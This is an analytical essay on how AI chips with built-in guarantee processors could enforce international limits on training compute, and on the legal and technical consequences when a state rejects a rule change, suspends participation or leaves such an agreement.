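# What AI chips should do when a state rejects a rule change or leaves an international agreement

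## How AI chips could enforce treaty rules, and what leaving would involve

Hardware governance of AI is the attempt to control the development of powerful AI systems through the chips that run them. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates nearly all the advanced processors in them, so chips are easier to count and control than software. Several proposals for international agreements build on this. Some rely mainly on registers and inspectors. Others would put the agreed rules into the chip itself, which would then not run a forbidden computation, whoever owned it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which four include a kill switch and three include a licence that the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) has to check. The comparison covers technical feasibility but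 not sovereignty, which becomes hard to avoid once a member wants to reject a rule change or leave the agreement.

Suppose that states A, B and C have agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, and that every new AI chip in the three countries enforces this limit. Two years later, A and B worry about what models just under the limit can do and want to cut it to 10²⁵. C refuses to sign, or goes further and gives six months' notice that it will leave the agreement. C's lawyers can work out what C owes the others after it leaves, but its data centres will still hold perhaps a million chips that enforce the old limit. Someone must decide beforehand whether those chips will keep the old limit, drop every limit or stop working.

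A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Regulators use the total number of FLOP used in training as a rough proxy for a model's capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) that would supply the same computing power.

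An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision common in training. At 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days and 10²⁶ in about 290. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with a 10-megawatt facility, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. The size of a data centre therefore does not show whether its owner has kept to a limit on total FLOP, because a smaller site can reach the same total by running for longer. Checking compliance requires counting the operations, and the obvious place to do that is on the chip.

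### The flexHEG design

One detailed proposal for such a chip is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned a three-part report to explore it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world. It could inspect, encrypt and sign whatever enters or leaves, and block operations that break the ruleset, the machine-readable rules the chip enforces.

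The enclosure protects this arrangement from the chip's owner. When it detects tampering, it wipes the secret keys on both processors. In a stricter version, it also destroys the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. The designers keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

A training limit is hard to enforce because a large training run is spread over thousands of chips, each of which performs only a small part of it. Under the proposed solution, each guarantee processor counts the operations that have gone into an intermediate result, such as a portion of the partly trained model, and sends a signed receipt with the result when it moves to another chip. The next guarantee processor adds its own chip's work to the total and blocks any step that would take the total past 10²⁶ FLOP. Petrie and colleagues think the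 remaining problems are probably solvable, including double counting and the possibility that a developer disguises earlier computation as training data.

A chip can use the same signatures for attestation, which means issuing a signed statement of its identity and the firmware and ruleset it is running. With these statements and the receipts, C can prove to A and B that a model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP without revealing the exact figure or how C built the model.

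Rules about a fast-moving technology need revision, so the ruleset is stored in firmware that the parties can update. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a basic configuration in which the manufacturer loads the public keys of a set of approvers, which are states or blocs, into each guarantee processor during assembly. The processor installs a new ruleset only if every approver has signed it. Each ruleset also expires after a set time, three months in their example, so that owners cannot simply skip an update they dislike. If C refuses to sign the cut to 10²⁵, the cut cannot take effect on any chip in the system, including those in A and B.

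Nobody could install such a system soon. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to build the hardware into all leading designs, and that older chips would then remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when chipmakers start. Retrofitting existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker might find it easier to separate an added component from the chip. Ansari graded twenty hardware mechanisms by readiness and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. He also notes that flexHEG research has not yet established how much a chip slows down when all its traffic has to pass through a second processor.

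As of early December 2026, there is no treaty of this kind and no flexHEG chip in use, but some chips' locations are already tracked. On 30 November, Nvidia began requiring young cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and estimates their location partly from signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It runs on the customer's servers and has no remote off-switch, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. US congressional leaders have cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which has not yet passed. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs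 on Nvidia*, but neither it nor Nvidia's requirement would make a chip refuse a computation.

### Agreements that verify and agreements that enforce

States could use flexHEG chips in two kinds of agreement, which differ in what leaving involves. In what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, each state uses attestations from its chips to show that it has kept to the agreed norms, but the chips can still run a forbidden job. States are restrained by knowing that the others would find out and retaliate, probably by dropping the norms themselves. If C decides to leave such an agreement, it can start a 10²⁷ FLOP training run immediately.

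In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips themselves will not run a forbidden job. C can announce its withdrawal, wait out the notice period and be free of any legal obligation, but its chips will still stop at 10²⁶ FLOP because C cannot sign a new ruleset alone. Aarne and Petrie count this among the design's most important advantages. A state that is strong today but falling behind in AI has reason to fear what a rival will do with its lead in five years, so it values a promise the rival cannot suddenly abandon more than one that depends on continued goodwill. The design also lowers the risk of a sudden race if the agreement collapses. Under a verification-based agreement, every member keeps a large stock of unrestricted computing power, so a collapse could start a race overnight.

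Aarne and Petrie also make a serious case against rulesets. If C secretly found a flaw that freed its own chips, A and B would remain locked to the old rules, and C could keep them there by refusing to sign any change. Under a verification-based agreement, A and B could respond immediately by dropping the rules themselves. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect verification to be more stable, provided it can deal with the risks that prompted the agreement.

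A real agreement would probably combine the two, because a chip cannot check every rule that states care about. It can count operations, but it cannot determine whether someone searching a computer system for weaknesses means to repair them or exploit them, and nobody yet knows how to define a "safe" model precisely enough for an automatic test. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest a hybrid in which the chips block certain kinds of training outright, while states share verifiable safety evaluations of other powerful models. If a state left this hybrid, its duty to share evaluations would lapse when the withdrawal took effect, but the block on training would stay in the hardware.

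Petrie and colleagues also describe a milder form, the binding commitment, in which a chip owner voluntarily places its chips under a ruleset for a fixed term. The owner cannot revoke the commitment before the term ends, and others can verify that it is in place. If the parties agree to renew well before each term runs out, a missing renewal gives early warning. If the drafters also match the notice period to the term, legal and physical exit could then fall on the same date.

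### Leaving in law and leaving in fact

In a ruleset-based agreement, C legally leaves on a set date, but when it can carry out the forbidden training depends on what hardware it can get.

One way for a state to escape the rules is to resume making its own AI chips, this time without guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie accept that no ruleset prevents this, but they expect the process to be gradual enough for others to react, and they note that no single state now has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. However, C could act before it had replaced all of its million sealed chips, because it needs only enough chips without guarantee processors for the run it plans. By the arithmetic above, 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass the 10²⁶ limit in about a month.

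For some years after an agreement began, C's fastest way out might be to use older chips rather than the sealed ones. Chips made before the agreement lack a guarantee processor, so only inspection and monitoring keep them within the rules while C is a member, and that supervision could end when C leaves. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research institute Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

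C could also try to break the seals. Petrie and Aarne distinguish between two kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has opened it, which is enough for an agreement that only verifies conduct, because a member that wants to be trusted will avoid leaving such traces. A guarantee about future use needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, which disables the chip before the attacker gets through. Ansari argues that tamper evidence, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals and inspections, is the right standard for AI treaties. That seems reasonable for states that remain members, but it does little about a state that has openly left, admits no inspectors and does not mind others knowing that it is cutting its chips open.

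It is not known whether a tamper-responsive enclosure would hold against such a state. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though an older IBM device was broken, and Petrie and Aarne do not claim that the current ones would withstand a government's laboratory. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out far more heat than these devices do. Even an imperfect seal could slow C down if every chip took skilled manual work to open, but a software flaw that unlocked all the chips at once would cut the gap between legal and physical exit to days.

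As long as the seals hold, the gap causes problems for both sides. C will say that foreign governments still decide what it may compute on machines it owns, under an agreement it has left. A and B can answer that they accepted limits on their own chips only because C could not abandon its limits overnight.

The drafters also have less freedom to postpone the matter than they might like. Petrie and colleagues point out that the owner controls what information reaches a chip and can therefore block any order to stop. A remote off-switch works reliably only if the chip needs regular permission to continue and the permission fails to arrive. After C has left, A and B can still offer to loosen the rules on its chips, since C will gladly install a signed release. They cannot impose tighter ones unless the chips already contain a rule for that event. Such a rule is an exit setting, and there are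 four basic kinds:

- *Freeze*: the chip goes on enforcing the last ruleset its state accepted, which for C means the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.
- *Revert*: the chip returns to an earlier ruleset or to a baseline ruleset, a restrictive minimum that allows only small-scale or pre-approved work.
- *Unlock*: the chip stops enforcing any treaty rule.
- *Lock down*: the chip stops working, for a time or permanently.

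## Who is bound when a state rejects an amendment

Under the basic flexHEG configuration, C's refusal to sign the cut to 10²⁵ FLOP keeps all three countries on the old limit. By default, international law would instead let A and B bind themselves to the lower limit while C stayed under the higher one. Drafters can choose either outcome, but the treaty and the chips should match. Otherwise A and B could be legally bound to each other to follow a limit that they cannot install on their own chips.

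The default rules come from the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which covers how states make, change and end treaties. Most of its rules on amendment and withdrawal apply only when a treaty doesn't set its own. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, although the State Department regards much of it as customary law, meaning established practice that binds states without a treaty. If the United States were to join an AI agreement, the drafters would be wise to write into it any of these rules they meant to rely on.

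### Amending a limit on training

Under Article 40, anyone proposing an amendment must notify every party, and every party may take part in the negotiation. Article 40(4) says the amendment does not bind a party that declines to accept it. The unamended treaty still applies between that party and the others. A and B would therefore be bound to each other by a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, while each would be bound to C, and C to each of them, by a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in C would breach no obligation. The same run in A would breach A's obligation to B but not its obligation to C.

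Suppose a fourth state, D, joins after the amendment has taken effect. Under Article 40(5), unless D declares otherwise, it becomes a party to the amended treaty and, in relation to C, to the unamended one. D must then observe one limit toward A and B and another toward C.

A chip cannot apply a different limit for each partner, because a training run is not directed at any one state. D's chips would have to enforce 10²⁵, which satisfies both obligations. This works only because the amendment made the rule stricter. If A and B instead wanted to raise the limit to 10²⁷ and C refused, they could release each other, but both would still owe C the old limit of 10²⁶, and any run above it would be a breach. The default rules thus let C stay out of a stricter limit and also keep the others from using a looser one. An amendment that neither tightens nor loosens a rule, such as a change to the format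 of the signed receipts that chips exchange, might leave D unable to comply with both texts at once.

A and B could also leave the treaty as it is and make a side agreement. Article 41 permits this if the treaty does not prohibit it and the agreement does not affect the other parties' rights and obligations and is compatible with the treaty's purpose. An agreement between A and B to lower their limit should meet these conditions, but one to raise it would not.

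All this assumes that the training limit is part of the treaty. The drafters could instead leave the limit out and have the parties promise to install whatever ruleset the approvers sign. A new ruleset would then carry out the treaty rather than amend it, so Article 40 would not apply, and C, in refusing to sign, would be using a power the treaty gave it. This is probably the better arrangement for numbers that may need changing every few months, but the treaty itself must then state how many signatures are enough and what happens to a state that withholds its signature.

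### Leaving and breaking the rules

C stays in the agreement when it rejects an amendment. Under Article 54, a state can withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, the presumption under Article 56 is that no state may leave, unless the parties evidently intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Under Article 44, a state normally has to leave the whole treaty, so C could not drop the training limit and keep its right to see the others' safety evaluations unless the text allowed a partial exit.

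In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how these rules would apply to an AI agreement with no exit terms. One remaining way out is Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely trigger is a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members. C would struggle to make that argument, because the article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and negotiators would almost certainly have discussed the danger from non-members.

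Article 68 lets a state revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect. C might give notice mainly to gain leverage over the disputed limit, then revoke it once A and B offered a compromise. The right to revoke would be of little use if chips did something irreversible during the notice period.

Once the withdrawal takes effect, Article 70 releases C from further duty to perform the treaty but preserves rights, obligations and legal situations that the treaty created earlier. It is unclear how this applies to a chip that goes on blocking large training runs. C could argue that its chips are still performing the treaty for it after its duty to do so has ended. A and B could reply that C performed that duty when it installed the chips, and that nothing in Article 70 obliges them to sign a release. C would probably be free under the treaty to try to break the seals. Article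 70 applies only where the parties have not agreed otherwise, so the drafters can avoid the dispute by stating which restrictions survive a withdrawal and for how long.

If C breaks the seals while it is still a member, Article 60 applies. It defines a material breach as a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not permit, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Such a breach does not by itself end the treaty or remove C from it. The other parties can unanimously agree to suspend or terminate the treaty, either with C alone or among all parties. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and C. Any party except C can suspend the treaty for itself if one state's breach radically changes every party's position. This condition fits a limit that each state accepts only because its rivals do too.

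B might therefore have a legal right to exceed the limit as soon as C's breach was discovered. But B's chips would still enforce the 10²⁶ limit unless C signed a looser ruleset, so B could not exercise that right on them. A state that secretly frees its own chips, which worries Aarne and Petrie, would thus create a legal problem as well as a strategic one.

The convention's procedure is also slow. A state that invokes a breach must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If C objects, the parties have twelve months to settle the matter before either side can request conciliation. The conciliators then have up to a year to report, and their report is not binding. A contested case could easily last more than two years, in which time rulesets with a three-month life would expire at least eight times. The chips' rules therefore have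 to cover what happens during a dispute, before it is settled who is in the right.

### Staying, leaving or being made to leave

Existing treaties depart from the default in several ways. Under Article 59 of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which govern how states report and respond to outbreaks, an amendment takes effect on a set date for every state that has not objected within a set period. Under Article 61, a state that rejects the amendment in time remains a party under the old text. On these terms, C could keep its limit of 10²⁶ by rejecting the amendment before the deadline.

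Under Article XVIII of the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an amendment binds every member, including any that rejected it, once two-thirds of those voting at the General Conference have approved it and two-thirds of all members have accepted it. A member unwilling to accept an amendment may withdraw by written notice, but it must still honor its project contracts and pay its budget contribution for that year. The right to withdraw over an amendment was most useful in the Statute's first five years, when members could not otherwise leave. An AI agreement could also begin with a period in which members may leave only over a rule change.

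This keeps everyone under one set of rules, but change can be very slow. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an amendment to enlarge its Board of Governors, and 25 years later too few states had accepted the amendment for it to take effect.

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, which founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, an amendment normally binds only the states that ratify it. But if the Assembly considers an amendment important enough, Article 94(b) allows it to decide that any state that fails to ratify within a given period will cease to be a member of the organization and a party to the convention. C could then be outside the agreement without having given notice of withdrawal.

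Expulsion is a serious threat to a state that depends on international air traffic. But in an agreement that mainly restrains its members, expulsion could reward C by freeing it from the limit. A rule like Article 94(b) would make sense for AI chips only if membership gave C something it could not easily do without, such as a supply of new chips, or if the exit setting kept the limit in place after C left.

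### The Health Regulations after 2024

The World Health Assembly adopted a large set of amendments to the Health Regulations by consensus on 1 June 2024, including a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". WHO's Director-General formally notified the parties on 19 September 2024, and most of them then had ten months to object. The United Kingdom reviewed and adopted all the amendments, according to a written answer in the UK Parliament, and they took effect for it in September 2025.

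Eleven states rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. The US government announced its decision on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline. The US was already leaving WHO, but the amendments would still have bound it if it had not responded, according to the US health department's statement *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025). A state that is leaving an organisation may therefore still need to reject a rule change to avoid being bound by it.

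This left three texts in force at once. When the 2024 amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, the full new text applied to most of the 190-odd parties. Ten of the eleven states that had rejected those amendments stayed on the text as amended in 2022. The eleventh, the Netherlands, had also rejected the 2022 amendments, so it stayed on the version from 2014. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia were still on the 2014 version too, because they had rejected the 2022 amendments, which shortened the timetable for future changes. The older, slower timetable therefore applied to them, and their effective date for the 2024 amendments was a year later. WHO publishes an appendix that lists the text in force for each state.

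Daily work under the regulations goes on, but the shared institutions have become harder to run. If the Director-General declares a pandemic emergency, the consequences for states that never accepted that category are unclear. A new committee is open to "all States Parties", although presumably only those that accept the amendment creating it will take part. Even vaccination certificates needed a technical consultation, to prevent problems for travellers over which format they carried. An AI agreement would have similar problems if C's chips issued attestations under one version of the rules and A's inspectors worked under another.

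Seven of the eleven governments rejected the amendments because their parliaments had to approve new international obligations first, and said they would withdraw the rejection once that was done. The 2022 amendments had cut the time for objecting from eighteen months to ten, which may have led some governments to reject changes they would have accepted given more time. An AI ruleset that expires after three months would leave parliaments far less time. If each new version counted as a new international obligation, many states might have to refuse updates they did not object to. This is another reason to have legislatures approve in advance the procedure for changing the numbers within stated bounds.

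### An AI treaty drafted around two vetoes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the complete text of a proposed treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours halting the development of AI systems smarter than humans. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, governs the agreement.

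Under Article XIV of the draft, an amendment takes effect once the Council reaches consensus. Parties outside the Council may recommend amendments, but the Council need not adopt them, and the article gives those parties no vote and no right to remain under the old text. The Vienna default does not help them, because by joining they would have agreed to a different rule. A state outside the Council that cannot accept a change would have to leave, and under the withdrawal article it would also lose its large AI chip clusters.

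Scher and colleagues limit the number of states whose consent is needed so that the agreement can adapt quickly, and they expect the consensus rule to protect it from short-term pressure to relax the limits. Adapting quickly is a reasonable aim for a technology that changes this fast, but middle powers would have to accept in advance, without a veto, whatever the United States and China later agreed. Governments that could not accept a change to the Health Regulations without a vote in parliament might find it hard to sign such a treaty.

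The consensus requirement also lets one state block a tighter rule as easily as a looser one, and rules may need tightening as better algorithms and data let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation. The draft therefore includes a faster procedure that lets a Coalition Technical Body change definitions and methods of implementation, including the training thresholds, subject to a veto by the Executive Council. Amendments to the articles still need consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly has an easier procedure for administrative and technical changes.

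When the Council cannot agree on an amendment, the amendment fails and the old text continues, but a disputed technical change could still go ahead if blocking it requires the whole Council. If either member can veto the change alone, the old threshold stays. Chips need to follow whichever rule the treaty adopts. Requiring both countries' signatures for every new ruleset would in effect give each country a veto over technical changes, even if the treaty does not.

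### When a state suspends without leaving

Governments sometimes act in ways their treaties don't provide for. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed either side to withdraw on three months' notice but had no clause on suspension. On 21 February 2023, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. Russia would no longer share data or admit inspectors, but it said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld its own data as a countermeasure. Neither country withdrew, and the treaty stayed formally in force until its term ended on 5 February 2026.

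Article 57 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty to be suspended where the treaty provides for it or every party consents, and a state can also invoke grounds such as another party's material breach. During a suspension, Article 72 requires the parties to avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. These rules did not settle whether Russia's suspension was valid, because the two governments disagreed about whether it had any lawful ground.

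C could do the same by ending attestations and inspections while keeping the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and it would still legally be a member. If the chips treated this as a withdrawal, they would apply an exit setting to a state that had not left. If that setting locked the chips down, it might push C into leaving for good. If the chips did nothing, C could remain only partly in the agreement for years, as Russia did. The drafters should therefore write a separate rule for suspension, with a time limit and a stated effect on the chips.

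The table applies these legal positions to C. Unless it states otherwise, it assumes that the agreement follows the Vienna default.

| Event | What C or the parties do | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | C declares that it will not accept the lower limit. | C remains a party under the old limit, while A and B can bind each other to the new one. On the IAEA model, C must accept the change or leave once enough members have accepted it. On the Chicago model, C can lose its membership. |
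| Silence | C lets the deadline pass without replying. | The amendment does not bind C. Under the Health Regulations, it would. |
| Deadlock | Too few states accept the amendment for it to take effect. | The old text continues to bind everyone, and nobody is in breach. Under the MIRI draft, a technical change might still go ahead if no veto stops it. |
| Suspension | C stops performing some or all of its duties but does not leave. | C remains a party. The suspension is lawful if the treaty allows it, all parties consent or C has a recognised ground. Otherwise, C may be in breach. |
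| Notified withdrawal | C gives notice as the treaty requires. | The treaty binds C in full until the notice period ends, and C can revoke its notice until then. Afterwards, C has no further duty to perform the treaty, except for any duties that the text preserves. |
| Disputed withdrawal | C claims to have left, and the others deny that its exit was valid. | C's status stays contested until the parties settle it, which may never happen. The United Nations, as Finke notes, does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. |
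| Breach | C violates an essential rule while still a member. | The treaty continues to bind C. The others may suspend or terminate it under Article 60, but it does not lapse by itself. |
| Collapse | The parties abandon the agreement, or most of them leave. | The treaty ends if all parties consent or replace it with a later one. Under Article 55, departures alone do not end it, even if membership falls below the number needed for it to enter into force. |

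## Keeping chips running while the parties disagree

A deadlock over an amendment leaves the old treaty text in force, but the chips' ruleset has an expiry date. If C refuses to sign the cut to 10²⁵ FLOP and the three states do nothing more, the ruleset will expire within months. Every chip under the agreement, in A and B as well as in C, will then either stop or fall back to a baseline ruleset.

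### Why rulesets expire

A ruleset's update lifetime is how long it stays valid. Expiry stops owners from skipping updates and gets repairs onto every chip. Aarne and Petrie expect early firmware to contain bugs, and they expect even sound code to need patches as AI technology changes so that it keeps doing what the parties originally agreed. They suggest a lifetime of perhaps a month for the first versions and longer lifetimes as the firmware stabilizes. Each update sets its own lifetime, so the parties could shorten it again if AI development sped up.

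States could try to manage without expiry dates by having owners attest to the ruleset they are running and retaliating against any that fall behind. This could fail with or without rollback protection, which stops a chip from reinstalling an older ruleset. Without that protection, C could attest to the new ruleset and then go back to the old one. If the chips do have it, C could wait until A and B had installed the new ruleset and could not return, leaving only C's chips able to exceed the new limit. An expiry date still allows some delay, but a three-month lifetime limits it to three months.

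Petrie and Aarne describe a variant in which chips need a regularly renewed licence to keep working, and each licence sets the oldest ruleset version allowed. A shorter licence period brings new rules into force sooner but makes more work for operators, especially those that keep their chips off the internet for security. In a deadlock, someone would still have to sign the next licence, so the drafters would face the same choice as with an expiring ruleset.

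Expiry gives each approver more power than a veto over new rules. If only a new ruleset signed by everyone can replace the expiring one, C can shut down every chip by withholding its signature. It could demand money, technology or a higher limit in return for signing anything, even a bug fix. Aarne and Petrie think this would be particularly dangerous if C had already freed its own chips, because its refusal would then disable only the other parties' chips.

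A signature may also be missing for reasons unrelated to any dispute. If C's government collapsed or lost its signing key, the chips would stop on the same date. Ansari notes that nobody has built a prototype of a system that requires several governments to approve a training run, and he lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an open question. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) recommends licences that last long enough, for example several days, for operators to restore a broken connection or bring in new licences on a storage device. A few extra days would help little in a political dispute, which could last years.

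### Who can extend a ruleset and who can block an extension

Aarne and Petrie propose letting some fraction of the approvers extend the current ruleset, which would change only its expiry date. A new ruleset would still need every approver's signature.

Let *n* be the number of approvers and *k* the number who must sign an extension. The extension fails if fewer than *k* are willing to sign, so blocking it takes at least *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. With five approvers and *k* = 3, two refusals still leave the three signatories needed, but a third blocks the extension.

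The same formula applies if a treaty lets *k* of *n* votes approve new rulesets. Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes that can block a new rule at *n* − *k*, which is one too few. A drafter who used that figure to guarantee a state a veto would leave it one vote short.

Suppose that A, B and C are the only approvers and that their dispute runs as follows:

- *1 January*: All chips install Ruleset 1, which has a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a lifetime of three months.
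- *1 February*: A and B propose Ruleset 2, which cuts the limit to 10²⁵.
- *1 March*: A and B sign Ruleset 2 and C refuses, so no chip can install it.
- *1 April*: Ruleset 1 expires unless *k* approvers have signed an extension to 1 July.
- *1 July*: The extension runs out, and the approvers face the same decision again.

| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals that block an extension | 3 | 2 | 1 |
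| Result on 1 April if only C refuses to extend | A or B extends, and the 10²⁶ limit continues. | A and B extend, and the 10²⁶ limit continues. | Every chip stops or reverts to the baseline. |
| Result on 1 April if A and B refuse to extend | C extends alone, and the 10²⁶ limit continues. | Every chip stops or reverts to the baseline. | Every chip stops or reverts to the baseline. |
| Signatures needed for a secret extension | 1 | 2 | 3 |

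An extension favours the party that prefers the existing rule, here C. If one signature is enough, C can refuse the cut, sign an extension every three months and keep the 10²⁶ limit for as long as it likes. No party can stop the chips by refusing to sign, but A and B also can't use the deadline to press C for a compromise.

If an extension needs all three signatures, C would probably still sign, unless it wanted another concession. A and B are more likely to refuse, and either could threaten to let Ruleset 1 lapse unless C accepted the cut. If only two signatures are needed (*k* = 2), A and B would have to make that threat together, and C could not stop the chips alone.

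This threat would also shut down the chips of the states making it. It is credible only if they fear models just under the old limit more than they value their own computing, or if they would lose less than C from a stoppage. In the early years of an agreement, a state with a large stock of older chips without guarantee processors would lose comparatively little. The drafters should therefore check who holds those older chips before setting *k*.

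Repeated extensions also keep the old firmware's faults in place. Suppose that in May an engineer finds a flaw in Ruleset 1 that makes chips undercount their operations. Fixing it requires a new update with all three signatures, and C could refuse to sign unless A and B drop the lower limit. An approver that was already exploiting the flaw would have an even stronger reason to refuse.

Petrie and Aarne's design allows different thresholds for different kinds of update. Changes to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could change a number within a range fixed in advance. If the treaty let any two of the three approvers set the training limit anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, C could not have blocked the cut, because it would have given up its veto within that range when it joined. Repairs could have their own threshold too, but the parties would need time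 to check that the code for a repair did not also change the rules.

Letting a supermajority approve every new ruleset would remove many more deadlocks, but a large enough group could then write rules against one member. Aarne and Petrie's example is a ruleset that slows down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state. They expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, and suggest that smaller states could share one approver's seat as a bloc. Each additional veto slows agreement. It also tends to loosen the rules, because a new restriction needs the consent of the approver most willing to take risks.

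### Secretly extending the old rules

A low threshold for extensions creates the opposite danger. Suppose C does sign Ruleset 2 on 1 March, and A and B install it. On 10 March, C secretly signs an extension of Ruleset 1 and loads it onto 20,000 chips in an undeclared data centre. The extension is valid, and the chips cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists. If they matched H100s and ran at 40 per cent of full speed, they could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations during one three-month extension, six times the new limit. C could then sign another extension in June.

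Aarne and Petrie propose three remedies, which the parties could combine: a higher signature threshold, attestation, and signing devices that cannot approve two conflicting versions.

Raising the threshold is technically simple, but it also makes an extension easier to block. If *k* of *n* approvers must sign, a secret extension needs *k* signatories and a blockade needs *n* − *k* + 1 states, so each signature added to the threshold reduces the number of states needed to block by one. With three approvers and *k* = 2, it takes two states to cheat and two to block. Aarne and Petrie point out that two approvers could still use this power to make demands of the third. They add that some people might welcome such leverage if it were used to insist on greater safety or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

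With only two approvers, either state can cheat alone if one signature is enough to extend a ruleset, and either can stop every chip if both must sign. The MIRI draft treaty would face this problem if the United States and China were the only approvers. Even with three approvers, a threshold of two gives little protection if two of them are close allies.

Attestation would show which chips had moved to Ruleset 2, and rollback protection would keep them there. C could use its secret extension only on chips that had never installed the new ruleset. It might therefore move some chips to a secret site and claim they had been lost in transit. It would not need many, because 10,000 chips, 1 per cent of C's million, could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

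Nobody can account for chips that precisely today. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced about 78 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI searched only for large sites, and the facilities it had identified housed only 15 per cent of the total. An agreement that tracked each new chip from the factory should do better, but it would still need a rule for chips that fail to attest by a deadline.

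Aarne and Petrie suggest that a government that loses chips could restore trust by verifiably denying them the operating licences they need. This would not reassure A and B if C issued the licences for its own chips, because C would have to prove that it had issued none for the lost chips. Petrie and colleagues consider this harder than proving that a licence exists, which only requires showing it.

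The most direct remedy is to keep each approver's private key inside a separate guarantee processor. The processor would put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed, keep a record, and refuse to sign any extension that overlapped with a newer ruleset. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

Backup keys may be one of the harder details. Petrie recommends keeping copies of a signing key in several places, because destroying every copy would permanently disable chips that depend on it for their licences. But if C had two signing devices with the same key and separate records, it could approve Ruleset 2 on one and extend Ruleset 1 on the other. To prevent this, the devices would have to share a record, or the other parties would have to check every device. Petrie and Aarne likewise think showing that an update was never signed would probably take evidence from every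 device that holds the key.

Until such signing devices exist, three approvers would probably do best to require two approvals for a new ruleset and set a short deadline for every registered chip to attest to it. C could then cheat only with another approver's help, and only on chips that the others would notice were missing.

### What chips could still do after a ruleset expires

Expiry would do less damage if chips fell back to a baseline ruleset instead of stopping. Petrie and colleagues suggest a baseline could permit two kinds of work. A cluster could run any workload if it was too small to be dangerous and had too little external bandwidth to work as part of a larger one. Clusters of any size could run specific workloads that designated authorities had signed as safe, such as a common scientific simulation or a particular AI model with its safeguards in place.

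Aarne and Petrie think that a baseline permitting most uses other than AI research and development could make extensions unnecessary. If Ruleset 1 lapsed on 1 April, hospitals and businesses in all three countries could keep using approved models while the governments negotiated. States might also be more willing to accept majority voting, since an outvoted state could revert to the baseline instead of adopting rules it opposed. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

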